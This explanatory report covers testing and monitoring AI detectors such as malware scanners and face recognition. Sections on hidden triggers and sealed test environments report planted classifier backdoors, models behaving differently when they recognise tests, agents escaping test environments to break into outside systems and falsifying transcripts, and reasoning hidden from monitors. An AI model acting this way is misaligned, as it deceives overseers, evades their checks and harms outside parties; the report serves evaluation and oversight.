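
### Hidden triggers

Suppose an engineer at the vendor plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes the detector clear any malicious file containing a particular trigger. The detector behaves normally on everything else. Testers are very unlikely to hit even a simple trigger by chance. If the trigger is four particular bytes at a fixed place in the file, and the bytes there are otherwise random, only about one file in 4.3 billion will contain it. Three million tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of including such a file.

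Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can turn any classifier into a backdoored version with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can slightly alter any input so that the classifier gives the answer they want. Without the key, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can find an input on which the two versions differ, however often they query both. The backdoored version will therefore do as well as the original on any test set. Even someone who has seen examples of altered inputs can't make new ones.

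White-box access doesn't always help. For certain training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient procedure can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and training data. The attacker follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. These training methods are much simpler than those behind modern face recognition, and the paper leaves open whether other popular methods are vulnerable in the same way. The theorems show what an attacker could do but don't measure how likely it is that anyone has done it.

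Because a search may fail, Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. A trainer could prove that it ran the agreed method correctly, using random numbers the customer supplied. The proof would take considerably more computation than the training itself. The customer would also need to know which method to specify, and most buyers of detectors are paying for that expertise. A customer could instead train the delivered model a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors survive this.

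A third option is randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input and can neutralise a backdoor if the user knows the largest change the trigger makes. But a malicious trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that makes a change too large for that noise to counter.

A company that buys a finished detector can rarely use the first of these defences and can't count on the other two. It can still ask who trained the model and who could have altered it. It can also run a second detector from an unrelated vendor, since a trigger planted in one product probably wouldn't affect the other.

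### Models that respond to being tested

A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. It also found that telling a model the purpose of a test changed its performance far more than telling it that it was being tested.

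Language models that rank alerts, read emails or take actions may behave differently when they recognize a test. Their testers should build test cases from real traffic and remove anything that marks them as artificial, such as made-up company names or a hundred urgent alerts in one minute. An ordinary malware detector or face matcher doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same file or photograph the same score wherever it came from.

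### What opening the box adds today

White-box access to a large model is more useful if somebody can explain what the activations mean. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts that people can understand. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned from full reverse-engineering to more practical goals, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

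Tools for reading a model's internal activity can find things that its outputs don't show. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating activations into ordinary text. One language model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the two together until the reconstructions are close to the originals. When Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a situation for a test without saying so. In another experiment, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing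 the model's training data.

A description can be fluent but wrong. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues more generally that reading a model's internals has problems just as fundamental as those of testing its outputs. It disputes the common assumption that a deceptive model's internal processing would be much harder to fake than its outputs.

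One of Lindsey's reasons for the change of focus is that outputs are becoming less informative. Developers often monitor a language model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly.

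For now, a reviewer can treat a suspicious finding from a model's internals as a lead and try to confirm it with ordinary tests. If inspecting the internals reveals nothing suspicious, that should add little to the reviewer's confidence. More established uses of white-box access, such as gradient-guided attacks, don't require understanding the model and are already available for face matchers and malware detectors.

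### Access without handing over the model

A vendor can let outsiders study a model's internals without giving them a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors send their analyses to the vendor's servers, which run them on the model and return the results. The vendor could also give auditors a mock model and mock data for developing tests, then run the finished tests on the real model and data. Some results would reveal enough for an auditor to reconstruct the weights, so the two sides need a way to settle disputes about individual requests.

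The auditors could also work on the vendor's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. Their model for legal protection is financial auditing, where contracts require confidentiality and the law restricts conflicts of interest.

AI companies have begun to try such arrangements. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for the nonprofit's staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, to examine how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

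| Subject | What Transluce and OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Models | Privileged access to a handful, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, with their unedited written reasoning |
| Records | Selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents that argue for a model's safety |
| Further requests | OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
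| Money | OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but does not pay Transluce or its staff |
| Staff | OpenAI must approve each person and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Publication | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and it can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report |

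These terms leave OpenAI with considerable control over what Transluce sees and what the public learns. The requirement to publish refusals limits that control, because readers can judge whether a missing test matters. A police force or bank that commissions an inspection of a detector could adopt the same requirement. It could also insist on seeing the full results, even if the vendor withholds them from others.

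Working on the premises doesn't guarantee access to the model. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI for six days. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers as well. The investigators therefore lacked the access that Cen and Alur consider the minimum. METR also found that the agents had successfully made small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out better forgeries that had escaped detection. If a security product can take actions, its buyer should have the logs stored where the product can't change them.

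### Sealed test environments

A test environment with no outside connection keeps the vendor's model and the buyer's test files from leaking. The Home Office compared bidders for its face recognition contract in its own test environment. If the test involves live malware or a model that can take actions, the environment also has to protect everyone outside it.

Such a seal can easily fail, as evaluators learned in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident after it deliberately gave agents internet access to make a hacking test realistic, and some of them acted against real people. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking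 tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. By October it could resume most of its testing.

Unlike those models, a malware detector under test doesn't try to hack computers, but a model that can close alerts, quarantine files or block addresses needs similar precautions. Sealing the environment may also change the result, because some detectors consult an online service about files they don't recognise and will miss more threats without it. The reviewer should supply a copy of that service inside the environment or state that the test measured the detector offline.

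### Rights to write into the contract

Few buyers can send a team to the vendor's offices, but many can negotiate before they sign. A buyer could ask for the right to do the following:

- test the product with its own files and attacks, before paying and at any time afterwards
- see where the training data came from, when they end, how the vendor labelled them and who could change them
- read the vendor's internal test results, including failures
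- have an independent expert inspect the model on the vendor's premises
- report serious failures to regulators and other customers

The contract can also set the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, in which an initial presumption is rejected only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the buyer presumes that a detector meets the standard, the vendor has no reason to supply evidence that might show otherwise. Under the opposite presumption, the vendor has to supply enough evidence to overturn it, which may mean opening its records. A rule that the upper confidence bound must lie below the tolerable failure rate puts this burden on the vendor.

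Cen and Alur show what can go wrong with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for statistically significant results but don't specify whether auditors should presume that a tool is biased or unbiased. If auditors presume that it is unbiased, employers gain by releasing as little data as possible. And if the tool is in fact unbiased, more data won't produce a significant result confirming that, because a significance test can only reject a presumption.

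### Checking that the tested model is the one delivered

A vendor might deliver a different model from the one the reviewer tested. It could send an older version by mistake, or save money by running a smaller one.

A buyer that runs the detector on its own machines can easily check that the delivered files match the ones tested. The reviewer calculates a cryptographic hash of the tested files, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single byte. The buyer calculates the hash of the delivered files and compares the two. The hash should cover everything that affects the output, including the code that prepares each input and the file that sets the threshold. A match shows only that the copies are identical, so any backdoor in the tested copy will also be in the delivered one.

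With a remote service, the buyer has no files to compare. The reviewer can instead save a set of test inputs and the model's answers, then send the same inputs again after delivery. If a replacement model would label 1% of such inputs differently, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inputs that scored close to the threshold are more likely to reveal a replacement. Comparing scores also reveals more than comparing labels, because even a small change to a model usually shifts some scores. Some services give slightly different scores when sent the same input again, so the reviewer should first send each input several times to measure the normal variation.

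Repeating the test inputs on the deployed model will catch most mistakes and many cost-saving changes, but a dishonest vendor could recognise those inputs and send them to the tested model. The vendor could also deliver a backdoored version of the tested model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a model can be backdoored so that no practical number of queries would distinguish it from the original.

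Providers may be able to offer better proof. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists recent progress on "provable inference" for language models. But none of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publishes such proof. Until providers do, a buyer that needs to be certain which model it is getting at delivery, or to rule out unannounced updates later, has to run its own copy.

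## Field trials with the people who act on the output

A buyer that has received exactly the model it tested still has to find out how well the model works at its own site. Cameras above a station concourse capture crowds from steep angles and in changing light. Real threats may be much rarer than in the earlier test, and the guards or analysts who handle the alarms have other work to do. A field trial tests the model under these conditions together.

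Some failures appear only on site. Computer Weekly reported that a review in Scotland found the national face search could not use a large share of police custody photographs, because a software fault had saved them below the recommended minimum size. The search would never find the people in those photographs, however well its algorithm had performed in the laboratory.

### From shadow mode to wider use

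It is safest to begin in shadow mode, where the model's output affects no decision. The company that wants to scan its mail for malware could send a copy of every attachment to the new detector for a month while still using its old scanner to block attachments. Analysts would investigate the new detector's alarms to measure the false alarm rate in real traffic and the daily workload. If 100,000 attachments arrive each day, one in a thousand is malicious, and the detector does as well as it did in the test, it will raise about 293 alarms a day, 200 of them false. At ten minutes each, checking all the alarms would take 49 hours, a full day's work for six analysts.

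Shadow mode has its own difficulties. If the analysts find a real attack that the old scanner let through, they can't ignore it, so the company should decide beforehand who may act on such findings. In a shadow trial of cameras in a public place, police would be scanning thousands of people with no prospect of catching anyone. Shadow mode also doesn't show how staff will behave when they have to act on an alarm.

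The organisation needs a limited live trial, in which staff at a few sites act on the model's alarms for a fixed period. The reviewer records how many alarms staff dismiss, how long they take over each one, whom they stop and what they find. Errors in a live trial affect real people, so the organisation needs a rule for ending it early, such as a maximum number of wrongful stops, even where the law exempts such trials from some safeguards. It should also define success before the trial begins. Trials often have hand-picked staff and close supervision, so the results may be better than those of routine use.

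If the trial succeeds, the organisation can extend the detector to other sites, ideally in random order, so it can compare sites that have the detector with sites still waiting for it. Total errors will grow as the detector processes more inputs. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that British police scanned 8.6 million faces with live cameras in a year, up from 4.7 million the year before. That many scans would produce about 34 false alerts at the Metropolitan Police's rate of about four per million faces, and 8,600 at 0.1%, the highest rate that British Transport Police expect in most settings.

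### Finding misses with planted cases

In ordinary operation, analysts discover false alarms but not most misses. In the malware example, the detector misses 7% of malicious files, so about one in every 14,000 files it clears is malicious. If analysts examined 1,000 cleared files at random, they would have only a 7% chance of finding a miss.

Comparing two scanners helps a little in estimating how many malicious files go undetected. Suppose the old scanner catches 850 malicious files and the new one catches 930, with 830 files on both lists. Together they catch 950. If the scanners' misses were independent, there would be about 850 × 930 / 830 = 952 malicious files in total, so only two would have escaped both. But scanners tend to miss the same difficult files, so the true total could be much higher.

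The reviewer can plant threats and count how many are missed. At airports, software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. Testers can also carry physical objects. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had taken mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

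For face recognition, the planted cases are volunteers on a test watchlist. The Metropolitan Police reported in 2020 that the system recognised about 70% of them in the force's early trials. The reviewer should record where each planted case failed. Suppose volunteers walk past the camera 60 times. The software raises 54 alerts, operators dismiss six of those, and officers lose eight more volunteers in the crowd. The software's miss rate is 10%, with an upper confidence bound of 19%, but the system as a whole, including operators and officers, fails a third of the time.

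Operators shouldn't know which cases are planted, and planted cases should be rare enough that operators don't come to expect them. A planted weapon must be a harmless dummy, and somebody has to be ready to call off the response.

### What trials of live face recognition measured

British Transport Police began a trial at London railway stations in February 2026. The force mounted cameras in the concourses, because vans would not fit, and used NEC's NeoFace Watch software with a threshold of 0.64. The watchlist was limited to people of interest to the force and used only custody photographs that it held. By June the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). By late September they had scanned over 500,000 faces, at a cost of about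 £320,000, and Liang still counted one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the technology.

Two other trials reported very different results. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes the force's trial of static cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) summarises a five-month trial by Western Australia's police, with 100 deployments at 43 locations.

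| | London railways | Croydon | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | over 500,000 | over 470,000 | 1,380,882 |
| False alerts | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Arrests | none from recognition | over 170 | 122 |

The railway trial gives good evidence about false alarms. One false alert in 500,000 faces puts the upper confidence bound on the false-alert rate at about 1 in 105,000, far below 0.1%. The trial gives almost no evidence about misses. If the system has a detection rate *d* and people on the watchlist pass the cameras *N* times, the chance of no correct alerts is (1 − *d*)ᴺ. That chance is 10% with a detection rate of 90% and one pass, and 12% with a detection rate of 10% and 20 passes. The lack of correct alerts could therefore mean that the detector is very good but hardly any wanted people passed it, or that it is very bad and missed many of them. Finding out which requires adding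 volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras.

In August, British Transport Police said they had deliberately set a high threshold to reduce misidentification (Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*). That can't fully explain the lack of matches, because the Metropolitan Police use the same minimum threshold. In four deployments between 6 and 8 January 2026, the Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned about 61,000 faces and produced 33 alerts, none recorded as false. At that rate, 500,000 faces would have produced about 270 alerts. The Metropolitan Police's watchlists included more than 16,800 people, whereas British Transport Police left out anyone wanted only by another force. Jaffer reports that officers at the railway deployments arrested four people wanted by other forces without help from the cameras. The restricted watchlist is therefore a likely reason for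 the lack of matches, though commuters may also be less likely to be wanted than people on a high street.

The trial does answer a practical question, because it shows that this watchlist at these stations produced nothing for the money. The force has nevertheless extended the trial to November and to Underground stations (British Transport Police, *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*, 2026). If it adds stations without changing the watchlist or using volunteers, it may only produce more uninformative scans.

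A much smaller trial can be enough for a narrow purpose. At the port of Holyhead in Wales, cameras scanned about 7,500 faces without a false alert, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The target was a false alert rate of 0.1%, and about 3,000 scans without a false alert are enough to support that at 95% confidence. The two interventions and one arrest are very little evidence of how many wanted people got through.

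In Western Australia, the dispute was over how to count errors. Police divided the nine false alerts by the number of faces scanned and got an error rate of 0.00065%. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) divides them by the 292 alerts instead, which gives 3.08%. Neither figure counts the people the system should have flagged but didn't.

The alert rate also varied by location. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras produced one alert per 15,000 faces, compared with one per 4,200 in the rest of the trial. A force that had tested only at the show would have badly underestimated the number of alerts elsewhere.

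Arrest totals are harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) notes that police did not say how many of the 122 arrests followed an alert. In September, they had already claimed a "tangible increase in community safety" (McConvey, 2026, *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans*). The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in Croydon was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier. British Transport Police also saw crime fall during their deployments, but attributed this to the wider operation and the extra officers, since the cameras had caught nobody. To isolate the cameras' effect, a force would need to send the same number of officers to similar places without cameras.

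### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

In the summer of 2024, New York police tried weapons scanners made by Evolv at 20 subway stations. Over 30 days, 2,749 scans found 12 knives and no guns, and produced 118 false alarms. At that false alarm rate of 4.3%, a million scans would lead to about 43,000 needless searches. About 9% of alarms found a knife, but the share that were useful may be lower, because police did not say how many of the knives were illegal.

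The scanners found no guns, perhaps because nobody carried one, because the scanners missed some, or because armed passengers saw the scanners and used another entrance. The published figures don't include a miss rate, which would help distinguish these explanations. Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, had told investors months earlier that subways were not a good use for the product, partly because of interference from the railway. The city was therefore testing the scanners outside the manufacturer's intended operating domain.

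A sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi had already tested Evolv's scanner with large knives, and the scanner missed them in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, the BBC reported in 2022. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused Evolv of falsely claiming that its scanners could detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the complaint, a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner at a school in 2022 and stabbed another student with it. When officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, half of the people scanned set off false alarms. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, agreed not to make unsupported claims, and had to let some schools cancel their contracts. A school that had tested the scanner with knives before signing a contract, and counted false alarms at the same sensitivity setting,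 could have discovered the problem without an injury.

### The operator as part of the detector

Someone who reviews alerts is in effect a second detector with its own error rates. If the reviewer approves a share *a* of the correct alerts and a share *c* of the false ones, review multiplies the odds that an alert is correct by *a*/*c* and lowers the detection rate from *d* to *ad*. For example, suppose a camera raises nine correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. If the reviewer approves 95% of the correct alerts and 10% of the false ones, precision rises from 0.9% to about 8%. If the reviewer approves 95% of both, precision stays the same and the system catches fewer wanted people.

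Police trials give rough figures for *c*. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the Metropolitan Police's early trials and described them in 2019. The software raised 42 alerts. Operators removed many errors by dismissing 16 alerts, and officers lost four people in the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22 people, but most of them (14) turned out to be the wrong person.

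The software has since become much more accurate. POST, the British Parliament's science research office, reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers spoke to six of the ten people wrongly flagged and did not stop the other four, so review prevented at most four of ten wrongful stops. Bot Mutiny quotes Western Australia's police commissioner as saying that all nine false alerts there led to an interaction. Unless the police left out false alerts that operators had already dismissed, human review there prevented no mistaken interactions.

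In a 1999 laboratory experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases, even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this over-reliance on a computer aid automation bias.

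Judging proposed face matches is difficult even without such pressure, because the software picks faces that resemble the target. In 2015, David White and colleagues tested people on candidate lists from a passport office's software. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better. Specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, so training can help, but routine experience apparently doesn't.

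The way the software presents a match also affects the reviewer's judgment. In a 2020 experiment by John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin, volunteers rated how similar two faces were after seeing a label that said they belonged to the same person or to different people. The labels moved the ratings by a full step on the scale, though they didn't make volunteers worse at telling faces apart. A reviewer who sees the word "match" will therefore tend to accept weaker resemblances.

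Better software can make the reviewer's task even harder by making false alerts rarer. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for an object missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1%. False alerts are similarly rare when more than 99% of alerts are correct, as in London. The experiment used simple searches, so the size of the effect may differ in police work.

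### From a match to an armed response

British police run many more face searches after a crime than Holyhead-style trials would suggest, and these searches rely heavily on human judgement. A trained operator compares the photographs the software returns and passes a likely match to an investigator. DESIblitz reported that after tests showed the software was biased, police leaders reissued training and guidance on these manual safeguards and said they were confident the safeguards protected the public. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate for an inspection.

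The inspectorate's November 2026 report found that some investigators didn't know a match was only intelligence that they had to corroborate before acting, and that some made too few enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Some users also uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. These findings don't give an error rate, but they show that corroboration varied from one investigator to another. A year earlier, the same inspectorate had urged forces to run more searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

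Staff can also correctly reject a false alarm without stopping the police response. In October 2025, a camera system made by Omnilert flagged a possible gun outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. The object was an empty crisp packet held by Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student. School security staff saw no weapon in the image and cancelled the alert. The principal did not know this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for help. Armed officers then handcuffed and searched Allen. Omnilert said that its system had worked as intended because it had passed the image to people for verification. In a test of only the software and the security staff, this would have counted as a success. If a reviewer had planted a false alarm before deployment and followed it all the way to the police, they might have found that a cancellation didn't reach everyone who had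 received the alert.

In war, outsiders may be unable to tell what a model contributed to a decision. A strike during the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026 killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US forces were using Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system, which helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes reports, sourced to US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds. That would give a single reviewer very little time, but many people may have shared the work, and the public evidence doesn't establish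 that hurried review caused the strike.

### When human review reduces errors

Review helps most when the reviewer has information or skill that the software lacks. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found in 2018 that combining one facial examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's output was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements. The examiner worked without seeing the algorithm's output, and the algorithm ran without the examiner's judgement, so neither result could influence the other. An officer who asks a person for identification also gains new information, but by then any wrongful stop has already happened.

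A human check of a model's output is worth much less when it relies on the same evidence the model used. Before Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting in 2020, face recognition software had returned his old driving licence photograph as a possible match. A detective put it in a lineup of six photographs and showed them to a security contractor, who chose Williams. She hadn't witnessed the theft and had only watched the store's video, which was also where the image used in the software's search came from. Her choice looked like independent confirmation, but she was comparing the same two faces as the software.

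Reviewers also need enough time, permission to reject an alert with no more justification than an approval requires, and a way to cancel any response that has begun. An organisation can check whether they use these powers by mixing known false matches into their work. If reviewers approve 49 out of 50 of these false matches, the organisation should choose its threshold as if nobody reviewed the alerts.

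## Monitoring after release and repeat review

A field trial measures a detector's performance over a few weeks or months. Afterwards, attackers change their methods, staff exchange new kinds of file, equipment wears, and the provider may replace the model. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives an example from airports. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) certified its screening machines before installing them, and screeners regularly calibrated them, which showed only that the machines were minimally working. When the Department of Homeland Security tested a sample of installed explosives detectors and bottled-liquid scanners in 2015 and 2016, some no longer met the detection requirements.

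### Why approval needs a monitoring plan

The approval should state what the organisation will measure, how often, who will look at the results, and at what values somebody must act. Many organisations leave out the values that require action. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops on monitoring that NIST's AI centre held in 2025. Participants asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, and said it was often unclear what anyone planned to do about an anomaly.

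A monitoring plan does not justify less testing before release, because monitoring finds some failures only after they have done harm and misses others. The mail company's detector catches 93 of the 100 malicious files among each day's 100,000 attachments and raises 293 alarms in total. If attackers switched to a method that doubled the miss rate to 14%, daily alarms would fall to 286. Nobody would notice that drop amid normal daily variation, but 210 more malicious files would reach staff each month.

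Essex Police paused its live face recognition in March 2026 after a study found that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The cameras had scanned 2.5 million people by then, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026). The group had warned almost a year earlier that the force had not checked the algorithm's accuracy. Essex Police could have commissioned a study of racial bias before it first deployed the cameras.

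### Signals that need no access to the model

| Signal | When it arrives | What a change may mean | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm volume | Same day | More threats, more false alarms or a different threshold | Misses |
| Distribution of scores | Same day | New kinds of input or a new model | Which scores are wrong |
| Operator overrides | Same day | More false alarms, or operators who check less | Anything that raised no alarm |
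| Complaints and appeals | Days to months | Harm to people wrongly flagged | People who don't complain |
| Delayed labels | Weeks to months | More misses or false alarms | Threats nobody ever identifies |
| Fixed reference inputs | On a schedule | A new model | New kinds of threat |
| Planted threats | On a schedule | A different miss rate | Threats unlike the planted ones |

Some of these signals are hard to interpret on their own. If operators dismissed 10% of face matches in spring and only 3% in autumn, the software may have improved, or the operators may have stopped looking closely. Inserting known false matches into their work would help to distinguish between these explanations.

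Complaints can reveal faults that automated tests miss. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how a bug introduced on 5 August 2025 sent 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. Users began to complain within days, but the company could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August a routine change sent more requests to those servers, and the bug affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. By then there were two other bugs. The company's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

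Those users could see the bad answers, but someone whose bank details are stolen by a virus the detector missed may never learn that a detector was involved. People who are wrongly flagged may not complain either, if complaining is too much trouble or they don't know they can. Rao and colleagues also describe this problem. A police force should therefore tell everyone it stops after an alert how to complain, and compare the number of complaints with the number of stops.

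Delayed labels are the most direct evidence of misses in ordinary traffic. The mail company can store a cryptographic hash of every attachment that its detector clears, then check those hashes a month later against an updated list of known malware. This lets the company find past misses without keeping anyone's documents. It should check every file after the same interval, because older files have had longer to appear on the list. The check will still miss malware that attackers altered for each recipient, since no other victim will have reported a file with the same hash.

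### Measuring drift

To compare this month's scores with those at approval, an analyst can use the population stability index (PSI), a statistic common in credit scoring. The analyst sorts the scores into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) × ln(*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the share of scores in band *i* at approval and *qᵢ* is the share now. The index is zero if nothing has moved.

| Score | At approval | This month | Contribution to PSI |
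|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the threshold | 90.0% | 84.0% | 0.004 |
| Below | 8.0% | 12.0% | 0.016 |
| Just below | 1.7% | 3.7% | 0.016 |
| Above (alarm) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.000 |

The total is 0.036, and lenders often ignore anything under 0.1. But the number of files just below the alarm threshold has risen from 1,700 to 3,700 a day, while the number of alarms hasn't changed. The extra files might be invoices in a new format, or malware that somebody adjusted until it passed. Analysts should open a sample to find out.

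The company needs its own limit for the index, which it can set by comparing ordinary weeks with one another during the trial. Chance has little effect on the index at this volume, since it would average about 0.00006 for two samples of 100,000 files drawn from the same distribution of scores.

### An alarm rule for small, lasting changes

Suppose analysts normally find 200 false alarms a day, with a standard deviation of 20. If they react only when a day exceeds 260, they will be slow to notice a lasting rise to 220. The statistician E. S. Page published a better rule in 1954, now called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". The company keeps a running total

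*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *xₜ* − 210),

where *xₜ* is the number of false alarms on day *t*. The 210 lies halfway between the normal level and the level the company wants to detect. On ordinary days the total tends to fall back to zero, and after a lasting rise it climbs.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 212 | 225 | 208 | 231 | 219 | 228 | 222 | 217 |
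| Running total | 2 | 17 | 15 | 36 | 45 | 63 | 75 | 82 |

With a limit of 80, the company gets a warning on day 8, although no single day looked remarkable. A higher limit means fewer needless warnings but a longer wait for real ones:

| Rule | Average time to notice a rise to 220 | Average time between needless warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Running total above 80 | 8 days | 11 months |
| Running total above 100 | 10 days | 2.5 years |
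| Any single day above 260 | 44 days | 2 years |

These averages hold if the daily counts follow a normal curve and don't depend on one another. Less mail arrives at weekends, so the company should first adjust for the day of the week. The same rule works for overrides, complaints or the PSI, with each compared to its own normal level. To apply it to misses, the company needs some cases it already knows are threats.

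### Planted threats in live operation

For decades, airports have tested screeners by projecting images of threats into the X-rays of real bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners who spotted more of the projected threats also found more of the real ones, so the method can show whether detection is getting better or worse.

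Threat image projection is less reliable as a measure of the miss rate itself. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than they found of the projected ones. One likely reason is that projected threats can look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, and 34% of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags.

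The screeners' scores also rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures each year.

These studies measured people, but planted files can also become too easy for software to detect once the vendor has seen them. The mail company should therefore use each file only once. It should send the files from varied addresses with ordinary-looking messages, and remove each one before it reaches an inbox, whether or not the detector flags it.

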